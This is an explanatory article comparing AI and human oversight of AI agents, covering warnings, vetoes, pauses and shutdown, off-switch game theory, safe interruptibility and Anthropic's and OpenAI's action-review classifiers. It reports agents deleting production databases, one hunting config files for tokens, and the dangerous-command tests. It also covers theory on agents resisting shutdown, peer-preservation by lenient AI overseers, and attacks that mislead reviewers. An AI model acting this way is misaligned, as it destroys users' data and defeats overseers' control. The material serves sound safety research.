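# Using one AI system to correct or disable another, compared with human intervention

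## What it means for one agent to intervene on another

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to act in several steps instead of only answering questions. Agents now edit files, send messages, approve payments and administer servers. Whoever runs an agent needs a way to warn it, overrule it, pause it or shut it down when it goes wrong. A person used to do that job more or less by default, but companies increasingly give it to a second AI system, and researchers have started to ask what this changes.

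On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes rental-management software. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* traces the loss to a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, from the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage that followed lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

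*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account of an AI agent that deleted a database without being told to. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token on the user's machine that gave it access to everything in the account, and used it to request the deletion. Railway's servers carried out the request immediately and offered no undo, although deletions through Railway's website had a 48-hour grace period. Railway later recovered the data and extended the grace period to requests like this one.

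No one reviewed that request before it ran. If the software had paused it and asked for a decision, a person would have seen one line of code with an opaque identifier, probably while busy with something else. A second model could have read the same line together with the user's instructions and answered within seconds. Either might have approved it. Here the coding agent is the *target agent*, whose behaviour someone wants to change or end, and the person or AI that decides on the request is the *overseer*.

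### Where an overseer can step in

A model on its own only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a *tool call*, which names the tool and the values to pass to it. Software around the model, often called the harness, reads the call, runs it, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Then the cycle repeats. Because the harness runs the calls, it can also block them, whatever the model writes.

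OpenAI's documentation for its coding agent, Codex, describes a sandbox, which limits what the agent can touch (typically the current project folder, with no network access), and an approval policy, which sets when the agent must ask before acting. A third setting determines who answers. If the user turns on automatic review, requests go to a separate reviewer agent, and the rest of the process stays the same. A user can therefore replace a human overseer with an AI one by changing a single setting.

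The most common checkpoint is just before a call runs, but *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists seven, starting when the agent forms a plan and ending when the system seals its record of the action. Checking the plan gives the overseer the widest view, but most current harnesses offer no clear place to do it. Checking at the moment of execution is easy to build, but by then the overseer has little information about what the agent was trying to achieve. It is also the last point at which the overseer can block an action without leaving anything to repair.

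### The kinds of intervention

The table sets out eight things an overseer can do, roughly in order of force, as they would apply to the PocketOS request.

| Intervention | Applied to the deletion | What the target agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The harness records the call and runs it | Everything |
| Warning | The overseer adds a note: this volume serves live customers | Everything, including the deletion |
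| Asking for a revision | The overseer sends the plan back and asks for another | Propose anything, including the same plan in new words |
| Veto | The harness refuses this one call | Everything else, including other routes to the same end |
| Undoing the last action | Railway restores the volume | Everything, including deleting it again |
| Revoking access | Railway cancels the token | Any work that needs no access to Railway |
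| Pausing | The harness holds the agent until a person or a condition releases it | Nothing for now; it resumes where it left off |
| Shutdown | The harness ends the session | Nothing, though processes it started may run on |

Logging does not change what the agent does next, so it is not strictly an intervention. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) likewise excludes from control any system that observes failures but cannot alter the run. However, an overseer needs the log to judge an action in light of earlier ones.

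Warnings and requests for revision are *corrections*, which change the target agent's course while it keeps running. *AgentTether* (2026) is a harness that, after each tool call, checks for repeated loops, drift from the task, unexpected results and earlier guidance the agent has not acted on, then chooses the least disruptive response. If the agent attempts an unexpected destructive operation, the warning names the type of action or the rule at stake but withholds the exact values the harness expected. Other corrections are less visible. The supervisor model in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) can add a hint to a tool's output or replace the output with a cleaned-up version. When the output is replaced, the target agent may see no sign that anyone stepped in, so it cannot respond to the change as oversight.

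A correction works only as far as the target agent follows it, and so does a standing rule that no software enforces. For example, Fortune reported that in 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database during a declared "code and action freeze".

A *veto* does not depend on the other agent's agreement. In the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a *classifier* (a model that sorts each proposed action into allowed or blocked) can refuse a call. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the refusal goes back to the agent with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), by contrast,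 a blocked action terminates the whole task. Two studies of the effects of "blocking" can therefore be measuring a veto in one case and a shutdown in the other.

Undoing an action is hard to place in the order, because it changes the world and leaves the agent as it was. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) treats rollback as recovery after an action has taken effect, separate from the decision whether to permit it. Rollback also has limits that a veto lacks. Railway can keep a deleted volume for 48 hours, but a sent email can't be taken back.

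Revoking access is broader than a veto because it removes a whole class of actions. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, calls this a soft stop and reserves "hard stop" for cancelling a system's identity and authorisations. An agent without access may look for it elsewhere. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other tokens, much as the PocketOS agent found its token.

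A pause keeps the agent's work intact. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, treats being temporary as the distinguishing feature of intervention in general. His simplest example is a driver who halts an automatic parking manoeuvre while small children walk past, then lets it finish. Pausing suits an overseer who is unsure. For example, OpenAI requires monitoring of certain training runs and tests of its strongest models, and expects the responsible teams to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm was false.

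Before an agent is shut down, it may have delegated work to other agents or started jobs on other machines. Perez's central observation about agents is that stopping the activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere.

### Four questions in one

"Does it matter who intervenes?" runs together four questions that can have different answers.

Researchers can find out whether people or AI systems are better at noticing harmful actions by showing both the same set of actions, already known to be harmful or harmless, and counting the mistakes each group makes.

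An overseer may notice a problem, though, and still not act in time. Perez describes a man caught at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly, so they had seen that something was wrong, but none of the riders pressed the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. An experiment that gives reviewers unlimited time cannot reveal this kind of failure. Detecting it requires records from working systems that show when the action began, when the overseer raised an alarm and when the agent stopped.

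The target agent may accept a veto and find a safer route, look for a way around it, or abandon work that was going well. Measuring this response requires running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the intervention. Testing whether the source matters also requires keeping the wording of the message fixed and changing only the sender it names.

Finally, an overseer may not do the job it was given. A person may stop paying attention after many requests, which the literature calls approval fatigue. An AI overseer might see the problem, have the time and authority to act, and still leave the other system running. One version of this is called *peer-preservation*, in which an AI fails to carry out a task because doing so would lead to another AI being shut down. Researchers can test for it by giving a model a task with this consequence and comparing its behavior on the same task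 when no other AI is at stake. A high score at spotting dangerous commands is not evidence for or against peer-preservation.

### Two ways of being wrong

An overseer's *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and its *false-stop rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks.

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 proposed actions, of which 20 are harmful and 980 harmless. It blocks 17 of the harmful ones and 49 of the harmless ones, so its miss rate is 15% (3 of 20) and its false-stop rate is 5% (49 of 980). Even with these fairly low error rates, 49 of its 66 blocks, about three in four, are mistakes, because harmless actions are so much more common. An overseer that approved everything would judge 98% of the actions correctly while missing every harmful one, so overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure here.

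There is a tradeoff between false stops and misses. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code first makes a quick pass, tuned to block when in doubt. On its own, this pass blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, it missed 6.6%. A slower second pass then re-examines only the actions the first one flagged. Because it can release actions but not block new ones, it lowers the false-stop rate to 0.4% but raises the miss rate to 17%. With only 52 cases, the 17% figure is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

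How many false stops are tolerable depends on the kind of intervention and on the harm a missed stop would allow. Anthropic points out that a mistaken veto makes the agent retry once, whereas a mistaken shutdown would lose the user the whole session. In Bhadane and colleagues' controller, a doubt that triggers only monitoring for a reversible action sends an irreversible one, such as deleting a database with no undo, to a reviewer.

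### Why companies use AI overseers

Speed is one reason to have an AI system intervene instead of a person. An agent's actions typically take between a tenth of a second and a few seconds each, so a person who has to read every request either slows the agent to a human pace or stops reading carefully.

An AI system can also review more activity than people can. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewer agent approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, so only three reached the user. Those figures come from ordinary work. According to Perez, in an OpenAI test that went wrong in July 2026,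 some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board that nobody had authorised. No team of people could have read those messages as they appeared.

The last reason is cost, mainly the cost of people's time. AI oversight also costs money to run, and OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Companies have mostly decided that the trade is worth it. In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and the PocketOS deletion was such a change.

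The basic worry about using one AI system to oversee another is that the overseer may share the other's faults. Suppose that one in every hundred of an agent's actions is harmful and that the overseer misses one harmful action in ten. If their errors are unrelated, one action in a thousand is harmful and gets through. If the overseer makes all the same misjudgments as the agent, it approves every harmful action, and one in a hundred gets through. Real pairs presumably fall somewhere between. Measuring the overseer's miss rate on a general set of dangerous commands cannot show where a given pair falls, because the commands that matter are the ones that agent found reasonable.

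Anthropic's 52 cases offer a hint of the problem. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier, itself a Claude model, had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite shared code history. Overeager agents make the same mistake when they treat a vague request as authorisation. This is consistent with the worry but doesn't establish it, since a model from another company, or an engineer in a hurry, might read the request in the same way. Anthropic's post doesn't make that comparison.

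Designers try to keep the reviewer separate from the agent it reviews. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier reads so that the agent cannot persuade it, and found that including them along with the tool results made performance worse. OpenAI gives its reviewer a narrower job than the main agent, which is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval step as an obstacle. Trębacz and colleagues still found that attackers could sometimes mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not present it as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

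A human overseer can have this problem too. Bhadane and colleagues describe an invented insurance case in which software extracts three separate exceptions to the underwriting rules, an agent condenses them into "one material issue", and a junior underwriter approves the policy from the summary. The underwriter adopts the agent's error despite sharing none of its training.

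## Formal models of interruption, and what changes when an AI holds the switch

Blocking a tool call does not determine what the target agent tries next. Over the past decade, researchers have developed a small theoretical literature on when an agent would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. They use games with two or three moves, and most of these models call the overseer "the human". However, the proofs only assume an overseer who can approve or stop an action, and whose decisions are statistically related to whether the action is good. The theorems still hold when the overseer is an AI, but this changes which of their assumptions are believable.

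### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the simplest formal model of interruption. A robot can take an action whose value to a person, U, may be positive or negative. It is designed to maximise U but has only a probability distribution over U, which the literature calls its belief. The robot can act at once and bypass the overseer, announce the action and wait for the overseer to let it proceed or switch it off, or switch itself off. The payoff is U if the action goes ahead, whoever allowed it, and 0 if the robot is off.

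Suppose the robot gives the action a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10), and switching itself off is worth 0. If the overseer knows U and always decides correctly, waiting is worth 7, because the overseer allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfect overseer, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The overseer's decision gives the robot free information about U, and free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

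Waiting helps the robot only if the overseer's decision carries information about whether the action is good. A switch that trips at random stops good and bad actions alike. If it trips half the time, waiting in the example is worth 2 to the robot, less than the 4 it gets by protecting itself. Most overseers are better than random but not perfect. If an overseer decides correctly with probability p, waiting is worth 10p − 3, which is more than 4 only if p is above 0.7, the robot's own confidence that the action is good. Whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should defer if it thinks the overseer is right more often than its own best guess.

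By this reasoning, it is correct for a robot to bypass a bad enough overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. But the robot itself judges whether the overseer is good enough. An agent that is wrongly sure of itself can bypass a competent engineer, and an agent that is completely certain about U will defer only to an overseer who never errs.

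Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their version of the game, the person first communicates preferences, and the robot uses machine learning to estimate U from them. If the person sometimes errs, the robot leaves the switch alone only if its estimate is uncertain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limit of their game, which is that the overseer is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out U for itself and then decide. A coding agent that can read its user's files and messages has many such sources.

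### How good an overseer has to be

Overseers may err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by having the overseer approve an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β is a noise parameter. At β = 0 the overseer never errs, and as β grows the decisions approach coin flips. An action with U = −1 is approved 27% of the time when β = 1 and 12% when β = 0.5. For U = −5 the figures are 0.7% and 0.005%.

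Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found the exact boundary for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot waits if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

So a robot defers more readily when it is less sure of the action's value (large σ), when it expects the action to do little good or harm (μ near zero), and when it thinks the overseer is consistent (small β). Compared with acting, waiting gains value when the overseer stops a harmful action and loses value when the overseer stops a good one. Agrawal and colleagues weight these gains and losses by the bell curve and rearrange, which moves the centre of the curve from μ to μ − σ²/2β and makes the gains and losses symmetric around zero. They cancel when the centre is at zero, which gives the threshold. For a negative μ, the same boundary separates waiting from switching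 itself off.

If σ = 2, the threshold is 2 for an overseer with β = 1 and 4 for a steadier one with β = 0.5. A robot with μ = 3, which implies about a 7% chance of harm, defers to the steadier overseer and bypasses the noisier one. Its expected payoffs are close, at 3 for acting at once, about 2.92 for waiting for the noisier overseer and about 3.03 for waiting for the steadier one. The game has no penalty for asking, but a delay that reduced the robot's payoff by as little as 0.05 would make it bypass both.

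The β in the formula is the robot's estimate of how error-prone the overseer is, not the overseer's real error rate. If a company replaces a tired engineer with a reviewer model that has half the noise, the target agent has more reason to wait only if its estimate also changes. An agent that underrates AI reviewers will bypass a good one, and an agent that overrates them will wait for one that approves harmful actions. In this framework, labeling a message "human" or "AI" matters only if the label affects the agent's estimate.

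A designer could try to secure deference by making the agent less sure of itself, since the threshold grows with the square of σ. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, and that extra uncertainty loses more value when the agent has more actions to choose from. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) write in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* that a robot that is too certain has little reason to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use. An AI overseer that answers in seconds reduces the delay from frequent asking, so a company using one could presumably tolerate a less confident agent.

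### An overseer with aims of its own

In these games, the overseer's mistakes fall on either side of the right answer. An AI overseer's mistakes may also lean in one direction, because training can give it aims its developers did not intend. Neither Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nor Agrawal and colleagues analyze that case, so what follows is an inference from their set-up.

In the earlier example, the action has a 70% chance of +10 and a 30% chance of −10, so taking it without review is worth 4 on average. If a lenient overseer holds the switch and approves every good action and two-thirds of the harmful ones, waiting for review is worth 7 − 2 = 5. The target agent therefore waits every time, but two-thirds of the harmful actions go ahead with approval. If a severe overseer instead stops every harmful action and half of the good ones, waiting is worth only 3.5, and the agent has a reason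 to bypass review. A company that watched only for agents evading review would notice the severe overseer and miss the lenient one. Peer-preservation, which later experiments measure directly, would be one source of leniency.

The game also treats the overseer and the person whose benefit defines U as the same person, so the overseer cannot be wrong about whose interests count. This assumption fails whenever the overseer acts on someone else's behalf, whether the overseer is a reviewer model, a contractor, or the junior underwriter in Bhadane and colleagues' insurance case. The human who comes closest to the game's overseer is a user approving actions on their own machine.

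In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) drops the assumption that the target agent is trying to benefit the person. The agent has whatever preferences over outcomes training produced, and it can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Under fairly mild conditions, such as that its preference between two outcomes does not depend on what else is available, an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. Thornley also argues that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more now to influence the button later.

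These theorems hold whether a human or an AI controls the shutdown button, but an agent's methods of preventing shutdown would probably differ. Thornley's list of such methods includes promises and threats, and the promise that works best on an engineer is unlikely to be the one that works best on another model. An AI overseer is also an agent that can be shut down. If it prefers to keep running, Thornley's theorems apply to it as well, and a company then has to worry about whether it can shut down both systems.

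### What the overseer knows

In the off-switch game, U combines what the action will cause with how much the person minds. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) separates the two. In its model, the agent knows more about the consequences, and the overseer knows more about the preferences.

Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed, so the grab will probably topple the stack. The floor operator cannot see the readings. She values a grab from a sound rack at +430 on average and a grab from a damaged one at −840. She gives damage a 30% chance, so she expects the grab to be worth +49 and would allow it. She would step in only if she put the chance of damage above 34%. The robot can only go ahead or ask, and asking reduces the payoff by 100. Because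 the operator would approve the request, the robot gains nothing by asking, so it goes ahead.

The harm comes from the operator's failure to treat the request itself as evidence, although nobody has bad aims or makes an arithmetical error. If both sides understood that the robot asks only when it has seen something wrong, she would stop the grab, and the pair would do better by 96 on average than if the robot never asked. Tong finds that the problem can be solved over repeated rounds if the operator learns from bad outcomes, or if the robot asks often enough for the request to become a credible signal. Tong applies the same numbers to a chief executive without technical training who supervises a coding agent. The agent has found a hidden timing bug that its proposed rewrite of the login code would expose, and the executive cannot see the bug.

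An AI reviewer could close that gap by reading the sensor data or the codebase itself, but it would then have to guess how much the person minds. Most of the classifier misses that Anthropic examined fit this pattern because they involved the user's consent. Together, these points suggest that human overseers will tend to miss facts about the action, while AI overseers will tend to miss facts about the person. However, Tong does not model an AI overseer, and a person reviewing a stranger's work would lack both kinds of knowledge.

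One formal model already puts an AI in the overseer's role, although it still calls the overseer a human. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extend the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the overseer chooses whether to trust or step in, but the overseer can change nothing unless the agent asks. They prove that, under certain conditions, whenever the agent benefits from acting more independently, the human is no worse off. The conditions are demanding. There must be one shared function that rises by the same amount as either player's payoff when that player switches to a better strategy, and asking must be a burden to the agent. Overman and Bayati treat these conditions as specifications that a designer has to build in.

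They tested the idea on simulated tool-use tasks with vague instructions, such as granting guests smart-lock access, where the agent could let in the wrong people. Two 30-billion-parameter language models played the agent and the "human", and training reduced safety violations. In a simpler grid world with patches of lava, the overseer did not know the agent's goal and, when it stepped in, picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The pair still learned to reach the goal without a violation. An overseer can therefore be much less capable than the agent and still be useful, if it reliably recognises the danger. Neither test covers an overseer with its own aims, because the training rewarded both players for avoiding violations.

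### Several agents under one switch

A single overseer often watches several agents. Agrawal and colleagues give each agent the same choices of acting, waiting or switching off, and all the agents choose at once without communicating. An agent is *individually corrigible* if, when every other agent is off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium without randomised choices, waiting is at least as good for each agent as acting or switching off.

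If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, as when two agents fix unrelated bugs, the property carries over from individuals to the group. The noisy overseer has four options (both actions, either one alone, or neither), and because the values add, this choice splits into two separate yes-or-no decisions. The other agent's contribution is then the same whether this agent acts, waits or switches off, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The proof holds for any beliefs and any number of agents.

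This result fails when the value of doing both actions differs slightly from the sum of their separate values. Suppose that doing both brings a bonus of 0.15, and that σ and β are both 1, so the threshold is 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 from its action alone will wait. If it expects the other agent to act, its own action adds 0.55, so it acts. Two such agents will therefore both act if each expects the other to act, and both wait if each expects the other to wait, and in either case their expectations are correct.

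The failure can also happen without any bonus. Agrawal and colleagues describe a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by an agent, and one marketing manager (β = 1) who has a switch. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, so the total value is 0.4 times the value of campaign 1 plus 0.6 times the value of campaign 2. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, with σ = 1. Since 0.48 is below the threshold, each agent would wait if it were alone. The table lists agent 1's expected value first, then agent 2's.

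| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can do slightly better by launching (0.41 against 0.39). Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). The only equilibrium is therefore for both to launch, which is worse than both waiting by each agent's own estimate. An agent that waits leaves the manager free to run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Launching first removes that option.

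The problem arises partly because the overseer's choices are noisy. A perfect overseer would always pick the best combination, so waiting would never be the worse choice. With a noisy overseer, Agrawal and colleagues found the same breakdown across many ways of combining values, and they regard the additive case as the exception.

In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each side gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one waits, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. Each side does best by matching the other, so joint waiting and joint acting are both stable. An AI overseer could change this if it gave approval fast enough to raise the lone waiter's payoff from 2 to above 3. Waiting would then be the better choice whatever the other side did, and only joint waiting would be stable. This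 is an inference from the payoffs, because Agrawal and colleagues do not vary the overseer's speed.

### Learning to avoid the switch

The games so far concern an agent that works out what to choose, but an agent that is still learning can pick up a habit of avoiding interruptions without reasoning about them. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets nothing. Trying to fetch a box now brings 0.5 on average, less than it gets for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors and avoid the more important job, although the person only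 wanted to keep it dry.

A second example from Orseau and Armstrong shows how this leads an agent to avoid the switch. The agent can collect 0.9 at every step by staying put, or 1 by taking a route through a place where an overseer can interrupt it and force it into an action worth 0. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, so without interruptions the route is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account stays put, and the overseer never gets a chance to interrupt it.

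"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour rather than as an event in the world. The designer specifies a trigger, a fallback behaviour such as stepping back from a cliff edge, and a probability of obeying the trigger. The probability starts below 1, because an agent that was always interrupted would never explore, and rises towards 1 over time. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again.

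Whether a learner is safely interruptible depends on one term in its update rule. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation. After each step it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the *best* available next action. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the next action that the agent *actually took*. If an overseer forced that action, Sarsa passes its low value back to the step before, and so learns low values for actions that lead to interruptions. Q-learning leaves the forced action out of that update because it is an *off-policy* method, which can learn the value of one way of behaving while following another. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also make Sarsa safely interruptible by having it update on the action it would have chosen without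 the interruption.

They leave open whether the same holds for policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly and often keep no such table. This matters because developers commonly train language-model agents with these methods. Overman and Bayati's two models learned by a policy-search method.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that several learners can undermine an off switch together. In its example, Adam and Bob ride in self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. The cars earn reward for speed and lose a little for driving too close. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but he does not dare to when Bob's car is right behind him. Braking slows Bob's car too, so it learns to tailgate, and Adam stops using his control even though it still works. Giving each car its own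 safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's.

The replacement that El Mhamdi and colleagues propose, *dynamic safe interruptibility*, has two requirements. Interruptions must not keep the agents from trying every action in every situation, and what an agent learns from a given step must not depend on how likely interruptions are. Agents that can see everyone's actions meet both requirements with a rule like Q-learning. Agents that see only their own actions do not, even in a simple game where two agents earn a point for choosing the same number, 0 or 1. If an overseer keeps forcing the second agent to choose 1, the first learns that 0 rarely earns a point but cannot see that the interruptions are the reason. El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by telling every agent whenever any agent has been interrupted and having all of them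 discard that step. The fix depends on what triggers the interruptions. If overseers interrupted only when a step led to one particular place, discarding those steps would teach the agents that the place could not be reached.

The guarantee covers any trigger and any forced behaviour, including those of a careless or malicious overseer, so it is useful when the overseer is an AI whose aims are uncertain. But it protects only what the target agents learn. An AI overseer may be learning too, and if its training rewards finished tasks, it could come to interrupt less often, as Adam did. This is an inference that neither paper analyses.

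### Where real overseers depart from the models

None of these results depends on the overseer being human, though real overseers, whether human or software, violate the assumptions behind them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state their main conclusion for an agent that defers to "another actor", and give a human as the example. In Orseau and Armstrong's model, either a person with a remote control or software that detects a cliff edge can trigger the interruption.

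In the model with noise parameter β, the overseer almost never makes large mistakes. With β = 1, it approves an action worth −10 about five times in 100,000. But real errors do not reliably become rarer as the stakes rise. Anthropic's classifier let through actions that it had identified as dangerous, and a person who approves requests by reflex may approve a database deletion as quickly as a harmless search. An overseer whose error rate does not depend on the stakes is closer to the earlier model, in which the overseer is right with probability p and is as likely to approve a disastrous action as a mildly harmful one.

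Most of the off-switch models also treat each request in isolation. In practice, approval fatigue means that each request makes a person's next answer a little worse. In Overman and Bayati's model, the players are penalized for asking and for overseeing, which discourages needless requests, but the overseer's judgement does not decline with repeated requests. An AI reviewer does not tire in this way, but it may repeat the same mistake whenever it sees the same request, and an agent that rewords a refused plan gets more chances to have it approved.

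All the off-switch results also rely on the overseer's decision giving the agent new information. In the example with a 70% chance of +10, an overseer that shares the agent's judgement completely always approves, so its approval adds no information and waiting is worth 4, the same as acting. The agent will then act alone if asking has even a slight disadvantage.

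## Experiments in which humans and AI review the same actions

The off-switch models take the overseer's error rate as given. Few researchers have measured it by giving people and AI systems the same actions to review. The largest comparison is Anthropic's, from August 2026. The company used it to explain why Claude Code would default to *auto mode*, which reviews actions with a classifier instead of asking the user. Later releases start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

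### The August 2026 comparison

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

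The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that it allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110. Testers stopped about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Chance can't explain a 75-point gap in a sample this large, but the choice of commands might explain some of it. Anthropic's engineers write that an overeager agent's action usually looks like reasonable problem-solving that has gone past what the user authorised. A planted command is obviously dangerous and presumably unrelated to the tester's task, which is the easiest kind of mismatch for a classifier to find. Anthropic also does not say how many different commands the testers saw. If a few dozen recurred, the 1,053 trials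 would be weaker evidence about the classifier than 1,053 different commands, because it would tend to give the same verdict each time a command appeared.

The testers also had little at stake, since the code wasn't theirs. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder, so it's unclear in which direction the setting biased the result.

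Tiredness explains little of the gap. If every tester had been as alert as those who saw the planted command early, the human rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%, still 72 points below the AI's. The decline is also hard to interpret because each tester saw only one planted command. The early and late figures therefore compare different people, and those who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth sooner.

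The most important figure Anthropic did not publish for this test is the false-stop rate, which is how often each side blocked harmless actions. A reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The vendor's involvement makes the counts harder to doubt, but the company selling the classifier still chose what to count.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These sessions avoid the artificial setting of an experiment, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on what triggers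 a flag. If auto mode sessions attract more flags for minor problems, a smaller share of them will contain serious harm even if the number of harmful actions is the same.

Two outside groups tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in content that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on those models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with every check switched off, so the test could show almost no benefit from the classifier. The reviewer in OpenAI's Codex cut the success rate against the model GPT-5.6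 Sol from 19% to 6%. Anthropic writes that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested, but it gives no results for human reviewers on either of these tests.

### How the classifier decides

Many of an agent's actions never reach the classifier. Auto mode allows tools that only read or search, and it allows edits to files inside the project folder because the user can review them through version control. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes elsewhere on the machine. Anthropic says auto mode also suspends user rules that would let a whole class of commands skip review, such as permission to run any Python script.

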